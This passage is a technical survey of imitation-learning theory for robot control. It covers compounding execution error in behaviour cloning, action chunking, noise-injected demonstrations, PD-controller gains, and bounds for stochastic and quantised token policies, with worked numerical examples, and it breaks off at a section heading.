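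The relevance of Theorem 4 depends on the machine. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning (when the action space is continuous)*, the slides of a talk on these results, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie note that unstable systems arise in aeronautics but less often in robotic manipulation. Theorem 1 is more relevant for a robot arm that comes to rest when its motors hold still.

### How special the construction is

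These theorems are worst-case in the sense that the family of problems is contrived, but they don't need an adversary who knows the imitator and picks the system that defeats it. The proof chooses between system 1 and system 2 at random, with equal probability, and the expected error is already exponential because an imitator that bets on one system is wrong half the time.

The result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the learner does not know the dynamics and cannot try them out. If it could, a single step would be enough to tell the two systems apart. From the state $(0.01,\ 0)$ with no action, system 1 moves to $(0.014,\ -0.006)$ and system 2 to $(-0.009,\ 0)$. A robotics team usually has at least a rough model of its robot and can run it, so for many teams the assumption reflects their choice of method more than their circumstances. It is more realistic for large datasets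 recorded on machines that the learner's developers do not have.

The other assumption is that the demonstrations are perfectly narrow, meaning that the component $y$ is exactly zero at every recorded state near the origin. If the expert wobbled by just 0.001 in $y$, the actions on the two systems would differ by 0.0023, and recordings accurate to 0.0001 would show which system produced them. In the idealised setting without measurement error, one run with a non-zero $y$ would be enough. Real demonstrations always vary a little, but a skilled operator holds some quantities very steady, such as the tilt of a full cup, and there the variation may be too small to distinguish from sensor noise. The theorem gives no estimate of how often this happens in practice, and its constants are not explicit enough to predict whether a particular robot will fail.

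This result is useful mainly as a counterexample. It shows that a smooth imitator with low validation error can be unsafe even when the expert and the system are both smooth and stable, so any guarantee for smooth policies needs a further condition. The horizon-free bound described earlier assumes that the imitator's own loop is stable, and the guarantee for behaviour cloning in the previous section needs spread-out demonstrations. In *Action Chunking and Data Augmentation Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) analyse how chunked actions and exploratory demonstrations can remove the exponential growth in error.

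## Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

The impossibility result for two stable systems applies when the imitator observes the state before every action and the demonstrations never leave the expert's path. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, change these conditions one at a time. If the system is stable in open loop, they keep the same demonstrations and let the imitator act in chunks. If it is not, they keep the ordinary imitator and add noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations.

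### Waiting for the system to settle

An *action chunk* is a sequence of actions that the policy predicts from one state and the machine executes without observing the state again. Suppose two runs are a distance $d$ apart when the policy observes them. Its actions in the two runs may differ by up to $Ld$, which can push the runs further apart. But if the policy then stops reacting to the state for a while, the system's own stability shrinks the gap.

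A simplified condition, meant only as an illustration, shows the balance. Let the chunk have $\ell$ actions, and let only the first depend on the observed state. The stability inequality then puts the gap at the next observation at no more than $C\rho^{\ell-1}(1+L)\,d$, so gaps shrink from one observation to the next if

$$C\rho^{\ell-1}(1+L) < 1.$$

With $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.8$, this takes a chunk of 5 steps for $L = 1$, 12 steps for $L = 10$ and 22 steps for $L = 100$. A policy that is ten times as steep needs only about ten more steps, because the required length grows with the logarithm of $L$.

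The pair of linear systems from the previous section shows the same effect without the simplification. At strength $\mu = 0.4$, system 1 enlarges a deviation in $y$ before shrinking it. We compare two imitators that both copy the demonstrations exactly. One ignores $y$, and the other mistakenly reacts to $y$ as expert 2 would, as if it were driving system 2. The table gives the factor by which a deviation in $y$ changes between observations when each imitator drives system 1.

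| Chunk length | Imitator that ignores $y$ | Imitator that reacts as expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 3.03 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.85 |
| 15 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Chunks of 15 steps make both imitators stable on system 1, and both are also stable on system 2. So a single linear policy can copy the demonstrations and stabilise both systems, which no smooth policy that reacts at every step can do. The second imitator still more than triples a deviation early in each chunk and recovers only because it then leaves the system alone for long enough.

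### How long a chunk has to be

The theorem needs an assumption about the later actions in a chunk, which also depend on the observed state. Zhang and colleagues suppose that the learner picks a policy $\hat\pi$ together with an internal model $\hat f$ of the dynamics. From the observed state, it simulates $\hat\pi$ on $\hat f$ for $\ell$ steps and outputs the resulting actions. There are three conditions:

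- The real dynamics $f$ are incrementally stable in open loop, with constants $C$ and $\rho$.
- Every policy under consideration is $L$-Lipschitz.
- The simulated loop of $\hat\pi$ and $\hat f$ is stable with the same constants.

The internal model need not resemble the real system. If the expert stabilises the real system with these constants, the class contains the expert paired with the real dynamics. The class is then *realisable*, meaning that one of its members reproduces the demonstrations exactly.

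Take two runs with a gap $d$ at the start of a chunk. In the simulation, the gap after $s$ steps is at most $C\rho^s d$, so the actions at that step differ by at most $LC\rho^s d$. The real system then has $\ell-1-s$ steps left to shrink the effect of that difference. The two decay factors multiply to $\rho^{\ell-1}$ for each of the $\ell$ actions, and the gap at the end of the chunk is at most

$$\left(C\rho^\ell + LC^2\,\ell\,\rho^{\ell-1}\right)d \;\le\; (1+L)\,C^2\,\ell\,\rho^{\ell-1}\,d.$$

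The factor $\ell$ grows slowly and $\rho^{\ell-1}$ falls exponentially, so a long enough chunk always wins. To guarantee that the chunked loop settles at a rate of at least $\sqrt\rho$ per step, the proof requires the right-hand factor to be no more than $\rho^{\ell/2}$. Zhang and colleagues summarise the necessary length as

$$\ell > \frac{\log\big(\text{a polynomial in } L \text{ and } C\big)}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

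They describe such chunks as short. The numerator supports that description, but the required length also depends on how quickly the system settles. With $C = 1$, $L = 1$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the proof's condition first holds at 42 steps, or at 61 if $L$ is raised to 10. With $L = 1$ and $\rho = 0.98$, it first holds at about 720 steps, which is more than 14 seconds for a robot that acts 50 times a second. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so shorter chunks may work, though the guarantee has little practical use for a slow system.

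Once the chunked loop is stable, the bound on execution error follows as it did for Tu and colleagues, by treating the expert as a disturbed imitator. The disturbance here is the difference between the expert's actions and the chunk that the imitator would have predicted from the expert's state. Let $E_{\text{run}}$ be the expected sum, over the $H$ steps, of the squared distances between the two runs in state and action, with each step's contribution capped at 1. Let $E_{\text{chunk}}$ be the expected sum of squared prediction errors on the expert's runs. Then

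$$E_{\text{run}} \le c\,E_{\text{chunk}},$$

where $c$ depends on $L$, $C$ and $\rho$ but not on $H$. If more demonstrations make the prediction error fall at some rate, the execution error falls at the same rate. The theorem doesn't require $M$-smoothness anywhere.

### Predicting a chunk and executing it

Many robot policies predict a long sequence of actions, execute only the first and then predict again. The impossibility result still applies to these policies, because they react at every step. The theorem concerns the number of actions a policy executes before its next observation.

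Zhang and colleagues tested this on "tool hang", a difficult assembly task for a simulated arm from the robomimic benchmark. They first trained a strong policy to act as the expert and ran it deterministically with full knowledge of the state. This ruled out two popular explanations for the success of chunking here, that it copes with hidden information or with demonstrators who solve a task in several ways. They then trained imitators on 100 successful runs to predict 4, 8, 16 or 32 actions, and varied how many of these the arm executed. They trained three models per configuration and tested each on 50 runs.

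Executing a few more actions before taking a new observation raised the success rate sharply at every prediction length, while predicting further ahead helped much less. Success declined for the longest chunks, which ran 32 actions at 20 per second, or 1.6 seconds without feedback. Chunking worked even though the theorem's third condition was not enforced, since the imitators were ordinary networks with no internal model.

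They also trained imitators with chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 actions on a six-dimensional version of system 1 with $\mu = 0.125$. Every imitator reached a training error of at most $10^{-6}$ on 100 demonstrations. With chunks of 1, the error grew exponentially, and longer chunks reduced it. The linear calculation suggests why chunks help even when they are too short to stabilise the system. Over 64 steps, an imitator that ignores $y$ multiplies a deviation by about 1,900 with chunks of 1, by 34 with chunks of 8 and by 5 with chunks of 16.

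The drawback of chunking is that the policy cannot respond to new observations until the chunk ends. If someone bumps the table just after an observation, the arm carries on as planned. If the system is unstable in open loop, errors also grow during that time. In the earlier system $f(x,u) = 1.9x + u$, an error of 0.001 in the first action of a ten-step chunk becomes a deviation of 0.32 by the end. Zhang and colleagues found that simple chunking was disastrous in HalfCheetah, a simulated running body with no stabilising controller underneath the policy.

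### The controller beneath the policy

Robot arms often meet the condition of open-loop stability because the learned policy outputs a target position, which a fast *PD controller* (proportional-derivative controller) turns into motor forces. The controller acts like a spring and damper connecting the arm to the target. When a sequence of targets is fixed in advance, the policy runs open loop, but the controller still uses feedback throughout.

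The strength of the spring and the damper affects how much harm an action error does. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analyses a joint of mass $m$ whose position differs from the expert's by $e$, when the policy's target is off by $\xi$. Near the expert's path,

$$m\,\ddot e = -K_p\,e - K_d\,\dot e + K_p\,\xi,$$

where $K_p$ is the stiffness and $K_d$ the damping. The stiffness appears twice. A stiffer spring pulls the joint back harder, but it also pulls harder towards a wrong target. If $\xi$ is rapidly fluctuating noise of intensity $v$, the position error settles at a variance of

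$$\frac{v\,K_p}{2K_d}.$$

Doubling the stiffness therefore doubles the variance, and doubling the damping halves it.

Seo simulated a one-kilogram mass with 50 actions per second and applied the same random action errors under four settings. A run failed if the position strayed more than 0.3 from the expert's path within one second.

| Stiffness | Damping | Slowest decay factor per step | Failed runs |
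|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 0.974 | 1% |
| 50 | 20 | 0.943 | 22% |
| 100 | 40 | 0.948 | 26% |
| 100 | 20 | 0.819 | 75% |

The setting where disturbances decay most slowly fails least, because so little of each action error reaches the state. A small $\rho$ is therefore not enough to make a system tolerant of errors. But $\rho$ does matter for chunking because, other things equal, the gentlest controller also needs the longest chunks for a gap to die away.

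The effect is strong enough to make validation loss misleading. Seo's bound on the probability of failure depends on the product of two numbers, the prediction loss and the controller's amplification. For one joint and $H$ steps, with amplification $\Gamma$, mean squared action error $\varepsilon^2$ and a permitted deviation $r$, it reads

$$P(\text{failure}) \le 2(H+1)\exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\,\Gamma\,\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

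Seo then trained networks to imitate an expert picking up a can in the robosuite simulator. The demonstrated motions were the same for all four controller settings, and only the targets needed to produce them differed. With a stiff, lightly damped controller, the validation loss was the lowest, at 0.27, but 89 per cent of runs strayed beyond the permitted distance from the expert. With a soft, heavily damped controller, the loss was 0.68, and no run strayed that far.

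Bronars, Park and Agrawal had already found this pattern experimentally in *Tune to Learn* (2026). Soft and heavily damped controllers gave behaviour cloning higher success rates on all six manipulation tasks they tested, despite higher losses. A softer spring needs a more distant target to produce the same force, which makes the targets harder to predict. To separate the controller's effect from the policy's, Bronars et al. replayed fixed action sequences with added noise matched to the average validation loss. Soft controllers kept the motion close to the original, while stiff ones failed completely. The advantage persisted on a real Franka arm, where they collected 100 demonstrations and trained a separate policy for each of four settings.

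Seo's formula assumes that action errors are independent from step to step and zero on average, which limits what it explains. A constant error violates this assumption. Setting the derivatives in the equation of motion to zero then gives $e = \xi$, so the joint settles as far off as the target, whatever the stiffness and damping. Errors that grow with the deviation, which cause exponential compounding, also violate the assumption. Seo suggests inflating the assumed error to allow for such dependence, but this does not establish that the loop of imitator and robot is stable.

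### Noise in the demonstrations

Legged robots and aircraft lack this stability. The worst-case result for unstable systems applies to every algorithm that learns only from the expert's undisturbed runs, so avoiding it requires different training data.

Zhang and colleagues propose a simple change. In some of the demonstrations, the machine executes a disturbed version of the expert's action, but the recording keeps the action the expert intended:

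$$x_{t+1} = f\big(x_t,\ \pi^*(x_t) + \sigma z_t\big), \qquad \text{recorded pair: } \big(x_t,\ \pi^*(x_t)\big),$$

where $z_t$ is random with length at most 1 and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The imitator later runs without noise, unlike in the noise injection that Maran and colleagues studied.

On the straight road, the noise sometimes puts the car ten centimetres to one side, and the recording then shows a correction of five centimetres back. Two such pairs of offset and correction determine the slope of a linear policy exactly. If the recording contained the executed action instead, every correction would include the noise. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 metres, estimating the slope with a standard error of 0.02 would then take about 1,900 recorded steps.

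Adding the noise to the actions, rather than pushing the car around in arbitrary ways, has a further advantage. Near the expert's path, a small deviation $\delta_t$ evolves approximately as

$$\delta_{t+1} = (A_t + B_tK_t)\,\delta_t + B_t w_t,$$

where $A_t$ and $B_t$ are the derivatives of the dynamics in state and action, $K_t$ is the expert's derivative and $w_t$ is an error in the action. The equation is the same whether $w_t$ is injected noise or a mistake by the imitator. The noise therefore carries the demonstrations in the directions where the imitator's mistakes will carry it, and it carries them furthest where mistakes grow most. Directions that the noise barely reaches have little data, but mistakes barely reach them either.

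Zhang and colleagues prove that the imitator must match the expert's derivative only in the directions that actions can excite appreciably. This makes it unnecessary here to have *persistent excitation*, the enough-variation-in-every-state-direction condition that control engineers traditionally require. Curvature in the dynamics also pushes the state slightly in other directions, but the effect is second-order, so we can handle it with a tube argument like the one for derivative matching.

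### How much noise

Noise makes it possible to estimate the policy's slope by comparing actions at two nearby states, but this works only if the policy is nearly straight between them. The earlier bound on the derivative error, $e/s + Ms$, applies here, with $s$ as the distance the noise moves the state and $e$ as the action error there. In the earlier example, with $e = 0.0001$, $M = 1$ and $s = 0.01$, the bound was 0.02. It rises to 0.101 at $s = 0.001$, because the action error hides the slope, and also at $s = 0.1$, because the policy bends too much between the two states. A bound of 0.101 is too large for an expert with $G = 10$.

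Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show another drawback of using only noisy demonstrations. Let $f(x,u) = x + u$ and $\pi^*(x) = -x$, in many dimensions. The undisturbed expert reaches the origin in one step and stays there. The disturbed expert is always at $\sigma z$ for a fresh random $z$, which in high dimensions is almost never close to the origin. For instance, if $z$ is uniform in a 20-dimensional ball, it lies within half the radius with probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million.

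An imitator can then match the expert on every noisy recording and still have a small bump in its policy at the origin. Smoothness limits the bump's height to a multiple of $M\sigma^2$. When the imitator runs without noise, it reaches the origin and the bump pushes it away. A single clean run would reveal the bump, but by the paper's lower bound, no learning algorithm using only noisy runs can avoid this squared error of order $M^2\sigma^4$, except with a probability that becomes small in high dimensions.

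The remedy is to mix the two kinds of demonstration. The main theorem takes half of the runs clean and half noisy. It assumes that the expert stabilises the system, that both policies are $L$-Lipschitz and $M$-smooth, and that the dynamics are smooth too. For noise up to some limit,

$$E_{\text{run}} \le c\,\frac{H}{\sigma^2}\,E_{\text{mix}},$$

where $E_{\text{mix}}$ is the expected sum of squared action errors on the mixed demonstrations. The exponential factor has gone, and there is no leftover term that grows with $\sigma$. Within the limit, more noise gives a better guarantee.

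The remaining factor $H$ is partly a product of the proof. If very large prediction errors are rare enough (formally, if the fourth moment of the error is at most a constant times the square of its second moment), the bound improves to

$$E_{\text{run}} \le c\,E_{\text{clean}} + c'\,\frac{H}{\sigma^4}\,E_{\text{mix}}^2,$$

where $E_{\text{clean}}$ counts only errors on the clean runs. With both errors at $10^{-6}$, $H = 300$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, and with the unknown constants set to 1, the second term is about $5\times10^{-9}$ and hardly matters. The noisy runs only have to make the imitator accurate enough to stay near the path, and after that its accuracy on the clean runs determines the result. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the horizon can disappear altogether, because in an unstable system a few large errors can ruin the rest of a run.

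The limit on $\sigma$ is the weak point of the theory. One condition in the proof of the sharper bound makes the permitted noise shrink in proportion to $(1-\rho)^{13}$, which is $10^{-13}$ for $\rho = 0.9$, before other constants. Noise that small is impossible for any robot to execute or any sensor to detect. The theorem is therefore a good reason to inject noise, but it can't be used to choose how much.

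### Results on running and walking bodies

In practice, large amounts of noise work well. Zhang and colleagues used HalfCheetah, whose actions have six components between −1 and 1, with an expert trained by reinforcement learning. Runs lasted 300 steps. For each setting, they trained five imitator networks, each with two hidden layers and a smooth activation function, and tested them on 100 fresh runs.

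With half of the demonstrations clean, the experiments compared noise sizes of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. A size of 1 disturbs each component by about 0.4, a fifth of its full range. Large enough noise improved the reward considerably over plain behaviour cloning. The results were about as good as those of DAgger and DART, which received the same number of demonstrations but collected them in five rounds, retraining the imitator after each. Very different noise sizes gave similar final results, which fits the sharper bound, where $\sigma$ appears only in the second-order term.

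Recording the intended actions improved performance, whereas recording the executed ones was catastrophic at these noise levels. Another comparison varied the share of clean runs from 0 to 100 per cent at $\sigma = 0.5$. The share made little difference once there were enough noisy runs, so the drift that theory predicts from purely noisy data was not a serious problem here.

The simulated humanoid tolerates less disturbance because it falls over. The largest noise used on it was 0.25, at which falls cut the recorded data to 80 per cent of the maximum. Noise injection still helped reliably, while DAgger and DART sometimes did worse. DAgger in particular depends on which states the imitator visits, and a humanoid imitator that keeps falling takes the expert to unhelpful ones.

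Action chunking and noisy demonstrations can be combined. On the tool-hang task, adding noise of size 0.05 to half of 50 demonstrations improved the success rate further. With long chunks, however, the expert's later actions respond to noise that was added after the chunk's first state, so a network that sees only that state can't predict them.

### Demonstrations that are already spread out

The guarantee of Simchowitz and colleagues for well-spread demonstrations, their Theorem 5, needs neither chunks nor added noise. The assumptions compare as follows:

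| | Stability | Smoothness | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action chunks | System in open loop; simulated loop | Lipschitz policies | Expert's own runs |
| Noise injection | Expert's closed loop | Lipschitz and $M$-smooth policies; smooth dynamics | Clean and noisy runs |
| Theorem 5 | Expert's closed loop | Smooth expert | Expert's own runs, with a spread-out probability density |

Theorem 5 depends entirely on the assumption in the last column, that the demonstrations have a density. A distribution has no density if it puts positive probability on a lower-dimensional set, such as a line within a plane. The demonstrations of the two linear systems have no density because half of them start exactly at $y = 0$ and stay there. Noise injection can work without a density over all states, since the noise only has to cover the directions in which actions can move the state.

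Varied starting positions naturally spread the demonstrations across states, but a good expert removes that spread. If cars start with a standard deviation of one metre around the centre of the lane and the driver halves the offset at every step, the standard deviation is about a millimetre after ten steps. This is harmless on a straight road, because the first few steps show how the driver responds to an offset. On a winding road, the right response may change from bend to bend, and the recordings of later bends contain almost no offsets to learn from. Noise in the driver's actions would keep producing offsets for the whole drive.

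## Policies that output probabilities or tokens

Many robot policies map a state to a distribution over actions rather than a single action. A diffusion policy samples its action from a learned distribution, and a policy built on a language model outputs tokens that stand for entries in a finite list of actions. The Lipschitz condition compares two actions, so applying it to these policies requires a way to compare two distributions. There are several, and only some stop errors from feeding back through the policy.

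### Distances between action distributions

The Wasserstein distance between two action distributions is the smallest average gap between an action drawn from each, over all ways of drawing the two jointly. The total variation distance is the smallest probability that the two actions differ. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie also use a relaxed version of total variation, the smallest probability that the actions differ by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon'$.

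A policy is continuous in one of these senses if the distance between its distributions at $x$ and $x'$ is at most $\kappa(\|x-x'\|)$, for some function $\kappa$ that controls how fast it may grow. Three pairs of distributions show how far the notions disagree:

| Actions at the two states | Wasserstein | Total variation | Relaxed, tolerance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.30; always 0.31 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
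| Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 and mean 0.30; the same with mean 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 |
| +1 with probability 0.50, otherwise −1; +1 with probability 0.51, otherwise −1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Two different fixed actions are at total variation distance 1, so a deterministic policy can be continuous in total variation only where its action does not change. A Gaussian policy with standard deviation $\sigma$ and an $L$-Lipschitz mean is continuous in total variation with $\kappa(r) = \kappa_1 r$ and $\kappa_1 = 0.4L/\sigma$, by the bound used earlier for noise injection. The second row is for a Gaussian policy with $L = 1$ at states 0.01 apart.

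If no two actions are more than a distance $D$ apart, the Wasserstein distance is at most $D$ times the total variation distance, so total-variation continuity is the stronger property.

### A small chance of a different action

Suppose the imitator has drifted a distance $d$ from the expert's path. A Lipschitz policy's action may then be wrong by $Ld$ at every step. If the policy is continuous in total variation, we can draw its action jointly with the one it would have taken on the expert's path, so that with probability at least $1-\kappa_1 d$ the two are identical and the drift has no effect on the action.

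A first-mistake argument then gives a bound. Let the system be stable in open loop with gain $G$, and let the imitator's action error on the expert's path be at most $e$. Until the first disagreement the drift is at most $Ge$, so each step brings a disagreement with probability at most $\kappa_1Ge$. If every step after a disagreement costs 1, and the cost is otherwise 1-Lipschitz,

$$\text{execution error} \le H^2\kappa_1 Ge + H(G+1)e.$$

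With $\kappa_1 = 4$, $G = 2$, $e = 0.0001$ and $H = 50$, this is about 2 out of a possible 50. Cao and Xie prove a more general version that also covers random dynamics and systems that are stable only near the expert's path. They suggest that a learner restricted to such policies may avoid the exponential growth that Simchowitz and colleagues found.

Gaussian noise helps less than it appears to, because $\kappa_1$ and $e$ are linked. When a Gaussian imitator copies a deterministic expert, the noise alone makes its average action error at least $0.8\sigma$. Reducing $\sigma$ lowers this minimum error but raises $\kappa_1 = 0.4L/\sigma$ in the same proportion, so $\kappa_1 e$ is at least $0.32L$ for every $\sigma$. With $L = 1$ and $G = 2$, the bound exceeds the largest possible cost after two steps. This is consistent with the impossibility result for two stable systems, which covers policies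 with Gaussian noise of a fixed size. The bound becomes informative when the expert has the same noise as the imitator, because the two can then share their random draws and $e$ measures only the gap between their means.

Wasserstein continuity does not give this protection. For deterministic policies it is the same as Lipschitz continuity, so every earlier counterexample applies. Cao and Xie add a short one with a linear system, an expert $\pi^*(x) = Kx + \delta$ and an imitator $\hat\pi(x) = Kx$. With $f(x,u) = 0.5x + u$ and $K = 1$, the system is stable in open loop and the action error is $\delta$ everywhere, but the gap between the two runs grows by half at every step, as it did for the car under $\hat\pi_B$. This example is weaker than the pair of systems in the impossibility result, because the expert drives the state to infinity and few people would record demonstrations from such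 an expert.

### Passing an obstacle on the left or the right

Human demonstrators often solve a task in several ways. If half of them steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a policy that outputs the average action drives straight into it. The demonstrators also remember which side they chose, so their actions depend on more than the present state. This branching conflicts with the earlier assumption that experts are stable, which requires nearby runs to converge.

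Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, move the stability from the expert to the learning method. For every recorded step they construct a small feedback rule, which they call a primitive controller:

$$u = \bar u_t + K_t\,(x - \bar x_t).$$

Here $\bar x_t$ and $\bar u_t$ are the recorded state and action, and the matrix $K_t$ steers the machine back towards the recording. A generative model then learns the distribution of whole chunks of these controllers, given the last few states. The machine keeps responding to its state through $K_t$ during a chunk, which it could not do if the chunk contained fixed actions.

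The controllers also solve a problem caused by random sampling. A policy that sampled a new raw action at every step could alternate between left and right and hit the obstacle, even though its distributions are continuous. A chunk of controllers commits the machine to one demonstrated path for a while and pulls it towards that path.

The main theorem assumes that the controllers make the system incrementally stable near each demonstration, that the chunks are long enough, and that the imitator is continuous in total variation with function $\kappa$. It bounds the probability that the imitator and the expert differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in state or action at any one time, when their runs are drawn jointly in the best way for that time. For a run of $N$ chunks and small enough $\varepsilon$,

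$$P(\text{difference} > \varepsilon) \le N\kappa(\varepsilon) + \sum_{h=1}^{N} p_h.$$

Here $p_h$ is the probability that, on the expert's states, the imitator's and the expert's controllers for chunk $h$ differ by more than $\varepsilon/c$, where the constant $c$ depends on the controllers' stability. With $\kappa(r) = 4r$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $N = 20$ and $p_h = 0.002$, the bound is $0.08 + 0.04 = 0.12$. Both terms grow only linearly with the number of chunks.

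### Making any policy continuous by adding noise

A diffusion network with Lipschitz activations and bounded weights is automatically continuous in total variation, but Block and colleagues point out that the constant can grow exponentially with the depth of the network. (How smooth trained flow and diffusion policies are in practice is a matter for measurement.) They therefore obtain the continuity by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the observed state before the policy sees it. For a policy that observes one state at a time, the result has

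$$\kappa(r) \le \frac{r}{2\sigma},$$

whatever the original policy was. The reason is that the noisy readings from two nearby states overlap heavily, and identical readings lead to identical distributions of controllers.

Suppose a policy goes right whenever the reading is to the right of the obstacle's centre and left otherwise. With Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ metres in the reading, a car five centimetres to the right of the centre goes right with probability 0.69, and a car six centimetres to the right does so with probability 0.73. The probability of going right changes gradually with the car's position, but the car still never steers down the middle.

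The noise must also be present in training. The learner pairs noisy states with the original controllers, so it learns which plans an expert might have been following, given an imprecise reading. Roboticists commonly train this way and then remove the noise when the robot runs. Block and colleagues keep it because removing it changes the distribution of states whose plans the robot copies. For example, suppose the expert's states and the noise are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Given a reading $\tilde x$, the original state is Gaussian with mean $\tilde x/2$ and variance $1/2$. If the robot adds noise to its true state, readings have variance 2, and the states whose plans it copies have variance $2/4 + 1/2 = 1$, the same as the expert's. If it uses its true state directly, the variance is $1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75$, so the robot copies plans from a narrower set of states than the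 expert visited.

With noise at both stages, the robot in effect follows the plan from a randomly chosen nearby expert demonstration. This preserves the expert's distribution at each moment, but the robot may take one chunk from a demonstration that went left and the next from one that went right. A guarantee for whole runs needs further assumptions, such as that the expert has a short memory.

The theorem for noisy policies no longer assumes any continuity. With $d$ state components, $m$ observed states and noise of order $\varepsilon/(\sqrt d + \log(1/\varepsilon))$, it gives

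$$P(\text{difference} > \varepsilon) \le c'\left[N\varepsilon\sqrt{m}\left(\sqrt d + \log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right) + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\sum_{h=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}[W_h]\right],$$

where $W_h$ is the Wasserstein distance between the learned distribution of controllers and the ideal one for noisy readings. (The chunks must also be longer than the observed stretch by a margin of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, to give the controllers time to work.) The factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ is demanding. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 20 chunks, an average Wasserstein error of $10^{-6}$ already contributes 0.2, before the constant.

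### What the controllers require, and how they performed

Besides recordings, the method needs a differentiable model of the dynamics to compute $K_t$. The model is used only to solve local control problems around each demonstration, not for long-range planning. If a robot already has a position controller, that can be used instead. Systems that make and break contact are hard to stabilise in this way, which is a serious limitation for manipulation. The theory also assumes that the policy sees the full state and may use a different rule for each chunk. The outputs are also larger than raw actions. With six state components and two action components, each controller has 20 numbers, compared with two for a raw action.

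Block and colleagues tested the controllers on a simulated planar quadrotor, with demonstrations from a controller that replans as it flies. A diffusion model trained on one demonstration with feedback matrices outperformed one trained on ten demonstrations without them. Adding noise to the data helped models trained with the matrices when they had only one or three demonstrations, but quickly ruined the performance of models trained without them. The comparison is not quite fair to ordinary behaviour cloning because the matrices contain knowledge of the dynamics, although obtaining them requires no further work from the expert.

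They tested noise at execution on three simulated manipulation tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, placing a can and fitting a square nut. When the noise was appreciable, policies that kept it at execution did much better than policies that had it only in training. But they did at most slightly better than policies with no noise, and only in block pushing with little noise and can placing with little data. These results support the claim that noise used in training should be kept at execution, but give little evidence that a lack of continuity held the noiseless policies back.

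### From continuous actions to tokens

A policy that outputs tokens needs a *quantiser*, a function $q$ that replaces each action with one from a finite list. The simplest kind divides the range of each action component into bins. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) uses 512 equal bins and decodes each token to the middle of its bin. For a range from −1 to 1, each bin is 0.0039 wide, so quantising moves each component by at most 0.002. A learned quantiser instead uses one network trained to compress a chunk of actions into codebook entries and another trained to reconstruct the chunk. Usually, developers then freeze the quantiser and train the policy to predict its tokens, as *CAP* (2026) describes.

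The log-loss theory for finite action sets covers predicting tokens but not decoding them into actions. If the expert steers by 0.0130 and the token decodes to 0.0137, the recorded next state resulted from 0.0130, but the robot will execute 0.0137. More data cannot remove this difference.

Cao and Xie write $\varepsilon_q$ for this quantisation error. With bins, $\varepsilon_q$ is a bound that holds for every action, $\|q(u)-u\| \le \varepsilon_q$, but with a learned quantiser it is only the average of $\|q(u)-u\|$ over the expert's runs.

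Their first bound is for experts whose token distribution is random. It assumes exponential stability in open loop and a finite class $\Pi$ of candidate policies, all continuous in total variation with a linear $\kappa$, that includes the quantised expert. With $n$ recorded runs and probability at least $1-\delta$, up to constants,

$$\text{execution error} \lesssim H\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + H^2\varepsilon_q.$$

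For $H = 200$, a thousand candidates, a thousand runs and $\delta = 0.01$, with the hidden constants set to 1, the first term is about 21 and the second, for 512 bins, is 78, out of a possible 200. More demonstrations shrink only the first term. For a Gaussian expert with $\sigma = 0.1$ and $L = 1$ on a system with $G = 10$, the hidden factor $\kappa_1G$ multiplies the second term by 40. Polynomial growth improves on exponential growth, but the bound is far from useful at these values.

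If a noisy expert is continuous in total variation, its quantised version is too, for any quantiser, because replacing actions with tokens cannot increase the total variation distance between two action distributions.

### Two states on either side of a bin boundary

Binning a deterministic expert's actions creates jumps. For example, the driver with $\pi^*(x) = -0.5x$ could have its actions sorted into coarse bins 0.1 wide, with a boundary at $-0.1$. At an offset of 0.199 metres, the driver's correction is $-0.0995$, which decodes to $-0.05$. At 0.201 metres, it is $-0.1005$, which decodes to $-0.15$. A two-millimetre shift therefore changes the executed action by ten centimetres, a slope of 50 compared with the driver's 0.5. The total variation distance between the two outputs is 1.

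The relaxed distance ignores the jump if the tolerance is large enough. The two tokens can differ by at most the change in the driver's action plus the quantisation errors at both ends:

$$\|q(\pi^*(x)) - q(\pi^*(x'))\| \le L\|x-x'\| + 2\varepsilon_q.$$

Here $\varepsilon_q = 0.05$. With a tolerance of $0.15$, the relaxed distance is zero for any two offsets up to $(0.15 - 0.1)/0.5 = 0.1$ metres apart, so the binned expert is still smooth to within that tolerance. This calculation requires a small quantisation error at every action. A learned codebook with a small average error could still decode the second token to $+0.8$ if the training data seldom contained that correction.

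The guarantee for deterministic experts uses bins and a tolerance of $k\varepsilon_q$ for some $k > 2$. Let the system have a linear open-loop gain $G$. If the expert's slope satisfies

$$LG < \frac{k-2}{k+1},$$

the term in $H^2$ vanishes, and up to constants

$$\text{execution error} \lesssim H\,\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} + H\,(k+1)(G+1)\,\varepsilon_q.$$

For $L = 0.5$, $G = 1$ and $k = 6$, with the other values as before, the two terms are 2.3 and 5.5. But the condition holds only if $LG < 1$, which is close to the requirement $2LG < 1$ that limited the plain Lipschitz argument and has the same drawback. On such a system any $L$-Lipschitz policy gives a stable loop, so the theorem covers only cases where feedback through the policy could not cause instability.

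### A codebook that traps the state

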